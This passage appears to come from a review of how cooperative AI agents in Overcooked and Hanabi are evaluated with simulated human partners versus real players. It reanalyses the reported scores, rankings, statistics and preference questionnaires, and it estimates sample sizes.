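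Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation. People could work around the odd habits of the other two agents, while the clone-trained agent had fewer such habits. If they are right, team scores should rise more during a game with the self-play agent than with the clone-trained agent. The recorded games would be enough to check this.

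They also suggest why results differed between kitchens. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the training clone was a very poor model of people, so the agent trained with it had learned to expect a partner who behaved differently from a real person. This would support the idea that a better human model produces a better teammate, but the kitchens also differ in many other ways.

The clone may instead have helped because it was erratic. An unpredictable partner forces an agent to cope with more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the population agent had also met varied partners and still did badly, but its population had only three members.

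Later results strengthen the objection. Yu and colleagues trained agents with pools of 36 artificial partners and no human data, then tested them with Carroll and colleagues' clones. In the ring-shaped kitchen, three of their four methods averaged about 160 points, while the best previously published result was 93 or 107, depending on the agent's seat. The variety of partners may not be the only reason for the higher scores, because these agents also had long training runs and a memory of the game. Still, an agent clearly does not need a realistic training partner to do well with these clones.

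### Hanabi with 56 testers

Hu, Wu and colleagues had each tester play with a human expert, a best response to the BoardGameArena clone, and their own agent, piKL3, in random order. Each expert had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

piKL3, called the *regularised agent* here, differs from the best response in three ways. It practised with simulated partners of varying skill, its training discouraged moves that the clone considered unlikely, and it searches ahead before each move to avoid serious mistakes.

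The testers did not know who their partner was. Every player had a random username, the chat was off, and both agents waited before moving, typically longer when they had no clear favourite move. The table gives average scores with standard errors. The testers rated their own skill.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the best response | With the regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
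| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The groups are small, so the two newcomers have a large effect. Their average of 10.00 with the regularised agent, with a standard error of 7.07, fits one game of 20 points and one of zero. The 20-point game accounts for most of that agent's overall lead of 0.45 points over the best response. Without the newcomers, the regularised agent would average 17.44 and the best response 17.35.

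Hu, Wu and colleagues also conclude that both agents did better than the human experts. The regularised agent averaged 2.64 points more than the experts, but the standard error of that difference would be about 1.95 if the two averages were independent. Every tester played with all three partners, so a comparison within each tester could be more precise, but the paper does not report one.

The best partner seems to depend on the tester's skill. Expert testers did best with other experts, while beginners and intermediate players did worst with experts. Hu, Wu and colleagues think experts know the same few sets of conventions from forums and discussion channels, which makes them predictable to each other. If this pattern is real, a proxy that represents only one kind of player cannot rank the three partners correctly for everyone.

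The clone also predicted scores poorly, overestimating the best response's score by 6.46 points, partly because that agent had trained with it. A second clone used only for testing, as in Overcooked, would have given a fairer forecast. The 16.73 points scored with the testers are close to the average of 15.88 for pairs of people on BoardGameArena.

The simulated skill levels did not reproduce the differences between testers either. Without search, the regularised agent averaged 22.99 points with the weakest simulated partners and 23.34 with the strongest, a difference of 0.35. With search, it averaged 14.47 with real beginners and 19.29 with real experts, a difference of 4.82. Search could hardly have created such a large gap, so this is further evidence that the simulated partners were too strong and too alike.

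### Repeated games with experts

In their second experiment, Hu, Wu and colleagues had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 for every point.

| | Best response | Regularised agent | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 | |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 | 0.097 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 | 0.058 |

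Both differences favour the regularised agent, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The p-values match one-sided tests, in which only an advantage for the regularised agent counts as evidence. Two-sided p-values would be about 0.19 and 0.12. Games by the same expert are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably even greater.

Experts scored higher in this experiment than the 14 expert testers had in the first one, by 4.3 points with the best response and 2.9 with the regularised agent. The gap between the agents shrank from 2.4 points to 1.0. This would be expected if people learn to work around an agent's habits over several games, as Carroll and colleagues suspected in Overcooked. But the experts in the second experiment were also paid directly for each point and knew who their partner was, and the averages from the first experiment are imprecise.

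Together, the experiments show that agents trained with models of human play can be decent partners for people they have never played with. The experiments provide much less evidence about how good those models are. The regularised agent's possible advantage with experts could come from its more varied training partners, the penalty on unlikely moves or the search. Hu, Wu and colleagues did not test these separately.

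They also did not include any agent trained without human data, so the experiments do not show whether a human model was necessary. Such agents had scored around 16 points with a similar clone, compared with about 23 for the two agents tested, and the researchers thought including the weaker agents would be unfair. In effect, they used scores with a clone to decide which agents people would play with, so they never checked the largest gap in those scores, about seven points, with people.

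That gap might have been much smaller. Off-belief learning, one of the methods that scored around 16, averages 21.04 points with the hanab.live proxies in the Hanabi challenge. The agents and the proxies both differ between these tests, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they are a good reason not to rule out an agent because of its score with one clone.

### Rankings with simulated partners and with people

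Even an examiner whose scores are too high may still rank agents correctly. In Overcooked, Yu and colleagues tested this with four agents that had practised with different pools of partners:

- **Fictitious co-play (FCP)** used self-play agents and earlier, weaker versions of them.
- **Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP)** used agents that earned a bonus for behaving differently from the rest of the pool.
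- **Trajectory diversity (TrajDiv)** used agents trained to produce different kinds of games.
- **Hidden-utility self-play (HSP)**, the researchers' own method, added agents with odd preferences. One might earn points for picking up dishes and lose points for delivering soup.

Sixty volunteers took part, divided equally among five kitchens. Each played 24 scored games, six with each agent. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. Carroll and colleagues' clones work in only three of the five kitchens because the other two also have tomatoes.

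In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) compared how three agents played with people in teams of two and three. Ten people each played one-on-one with an agent, and another 20 played in pairs with an agent as the third cook. The agents were MEP; GAMMA, which learns a generative model of many possible partners; and the researchers' own influence-based team steering (IBTS). During training, IBTS rewards an agent for actions that make a teammate more likely to respond usefully. It then steers the team towards patterns of play that worked well in earlier training.

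They simulated people by giving the language model GPT-5-mini a game manual and telling it to act in an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic way. Unlike clones, these partners were not trained to predict human moves in Overcooked.

In the table, the scores from Yu and colleagues are averages over the two seats. The simulated scores from Sheng and Paleja are averages over all kitchens, team sizes and personalities, because their paper does not list separate scores.

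| Test | With simulated partners | With people | Does the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, five kitchens | Clone-trained agent ahead of self-play and population agents | The same overall | Yes for the best agent, with a smaller lead |
| Yu and colleagues, Asymmetric Advantages | HSP 259, MEP 248, FCP 243, TrajDiv 242 | FCP 330, HSP 327, MEP 327, TrajDiv 324 | No, but people's scores are nearly tied |
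| Same study, Coordination Ring | MEP 163, FCP 161, HSP 160, TrajDiv 146 | MEP 188, HSP 187, FCP 183, TrajDiv 181 | Nearly, FCP and HSP swap |
| Same study, Counter Circuit | MEP 110, HSP 107, FCP 94, TrajDiv 57 | HSP 157, MEP 136, FCP 123, TrajDiv 109 | No, the best agent changes |
| Sheng and Paleja, Pipeline, two cooks | IBTS 187, GAMMA 159, MEP 134 | IBTS 251, MEP 217, GAMMA 174 | Best agent only |
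| Same study, Forced Coordination, three cooks | As above | IBTS 479, MEP 435, GAMMA 423 | Best agent only |

In Yu and colleagues' three kitchens, results with the clones agree with results with people on 14 of the 18 pairwise comparisons between agents. Nine of those agreements involve TrajDiv, which finishes last in every kitchen. Among the other three agents, the results agree on only five of nine comparisons, about what chance would give. Many of the differences between agents are so small that some of the disagreements could be noise.

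The disagreement in Counter Circuit is harder to dismiss. MEP was three points ahead of HSP with the clones, but HSP was 21 points ahead with people, which is about one extra soup per game. An efficient way to play this kitchen is for one cook to pass onions across the middle counter to the other, who puts them in a pot. HSP passed onions this way more often than the other agents, and participants reported that it was the only one that could do it from both sides. The clone plays this kitchen badly, so it may have given HSP few chances to use this skill.

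A cruder partner, a program by Yu and colleagues that only puts onions on the middle counter, did better here. HSP scored about 148 with it and MEP about 111, the same order as with people. The program would surely be terrible at predicting human moves, but it tests a skill that matters in this kitchen. It was not a good test in general, though, because TrajDiv scored almost as high with it as MEP did. With another program, which puts onions on any counter, TrajDiv scored higher than FCP, which doesn't match the results with people.

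The clones' scores cannot be compared directly with the participants' because Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before each of the agents' moves in the human games, to make the agents about as fast as people. The results for Asymmetric Advantages also probably contain a misprint, since TrajDiv and HSP have exactly the same average (318.8) and spread (48.97) in one seat. The true HSP score could change the ranking in that kitchen.

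In Sheng and Paleja's study, scores with the language model partners identified the best agent but ranked GAMMA above MEP, while people scored higher with MEP in both kitchens in the table. The comparison is rough because the simulated scores are averages over many settings. Sheng and Paleja highlight these two kitchens because IBTS was significantly better than both rivals there. The other eight of their 12 comparisons between IBTS and a rival were not significant.

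Each test had only ten participants or pairs, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Its clearest result is that IBTS outscored GAMMA in the two-cook Pipeline kitchen, where onions have to go through many steps before anyone earns a reward. The p-value of 0.0039 is the smallest that a two-sided test of this kind can give for ten people after the researchers' correction, so if they used a two-sided test, every participant must have scored higher with IBTS.

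The size of the advantage also varied between simulated partners. In the same kitchen, IBTS beat MEP by 16.5% with AI partners from training, by 106.8% with the language model, and by 15.9% with people. The close match between the AI partners from training and people could be a coincidence, since IBTS also won by 17.1% with those AI partners in the three-cook version of this kitchen, where the difference with people was not significant.

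### Preferences and team scores

People can prefer one teammate to another even when they score about the same with both. Before the scored games, Yu and colleagues let participants play freely with all four agents and rank them by how helpful they were. For each pair of agents, the researchers took the share of people who ranked the first higher and subtracted the share who ranked the second higher. Participants strongly preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher.

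In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, the preferred agent, HSP, had the lowest average score, 319 points. FCP had the highest, 336, but scores varied so much between games that the difference means little. Players in this kitchen can make onion or tomato soup, which earn the same number of points, but onion soup is more efficient because the tomatoes are far away. A soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns nothing.

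Some people wanted to cook tomatoes anyway. The three agents other than HSP kept adding onions to pots that already had tomatoes, which ruined the soup. HSP did this less often and was the only agent that ever added another tomato to such a pot. Participants commonly agreed it was the best partner in this kitchen. Testing with a proxy that always cooked onions would miss this difference, and testing with one that sometimes cooked tomatoes would show it only in the score.

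Enjoyment and trust can also affect later scores. Hu, Wu and colleagues warn that people may stop playing in their usual way, or quit, if their partner's moves seem senseless. A proxy keeps playing no matter what its partner does, so its scores cannot reflect this effect.

After participants had played with each agent, Sheng and Paleja asked them about fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. People generally rated IBTS well compared with MEP and GAMMA. In the three-cook teams, however, they trusted their human teammate more than any agent, so a higher team score was evidently not enough for people to trust an agent as much as a person.

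Researchers have often written their own questions for such studies, which makes the answers hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers two standard questionnaires. The *Perceived Cooperativity Scale* measures how capable and cooperative participants found their partner in a single task. The *Teaming Perception Scale* measures whether participants felt that they and their partner were a team, including how much each supported the other. Three studies, one using a cooperative card game, tested the scales with 409 participants in total, and both scales distinguished between better and worse partners.

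The theory behind the first scale includes *interpredictability*, the condition that each partner can anticipate what the other will do. Tests on held-out games measure how well a model predicts people, but not how well people can predict the agent. A person who cannot anticipate an agent's moves may still score well by adapting, but will probably find the game more tiring or frustrating.

Both questionnaires also have a version for human partners, which could help validate proxies. Researchers could have people play with either a proxy or another person, without telling them which, and then fill in the same questionnaire. If ratings of the proxy clearly differed from ratings of human partners of similar skill, the proxy's play would differ from a human's in some way, even if its prediction accuracy and team scores looked right.

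### The missing test of the Hanabi challenge proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues say their proxies still need to be validated in play with real people. None of these experiments does that. Hu, Wu and colleagues ran theirs before the proxies existed, and mostly with people from outside the hanab.live community. The other studies used a different game, Overcooked.

In a direct test, people who follow the H-Group conventions would play some games with the proxies and some with strangers from the same community, to check whether the two kinds of partner lead to similar scores. They would also play with several agents from the challenge leaderboard, to check whether the proxies rank those agents correctly. The players should vary in skill, since the best partner may not be the same for all of them.

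The scores of Hu, Wu and colleagues give an idea of how many games this would take. Their standard errors imply that scores varied from game to game with a standard deviation of about 9.5 points for the mixed group of testers and about 6 for the experts in the second experiment. The number of games needed with each agent is roughly

n ≈ 16 σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true difference in average score. With that many independent games, a test at the 5% level would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

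| Two-player agents | Difference with the proxies | Games per agent, mixed testers | Games per agent, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning and self-play | 10.9 points | About 12 | About 5 |
| Off-belief learning and best response | 1.6 points | About 540 | About 200 |

An experiment the size of the first one by Hu, Wu and colleagues could therefore test whether the self-play agent is also much worse than off-belief learning with people, but it would be far too small to show which of the top two agents is better. Fewer games would be needed if the same people played with both agents, or if both agents played the same deals. However, several games by one person would provide less information than the same number by different people.
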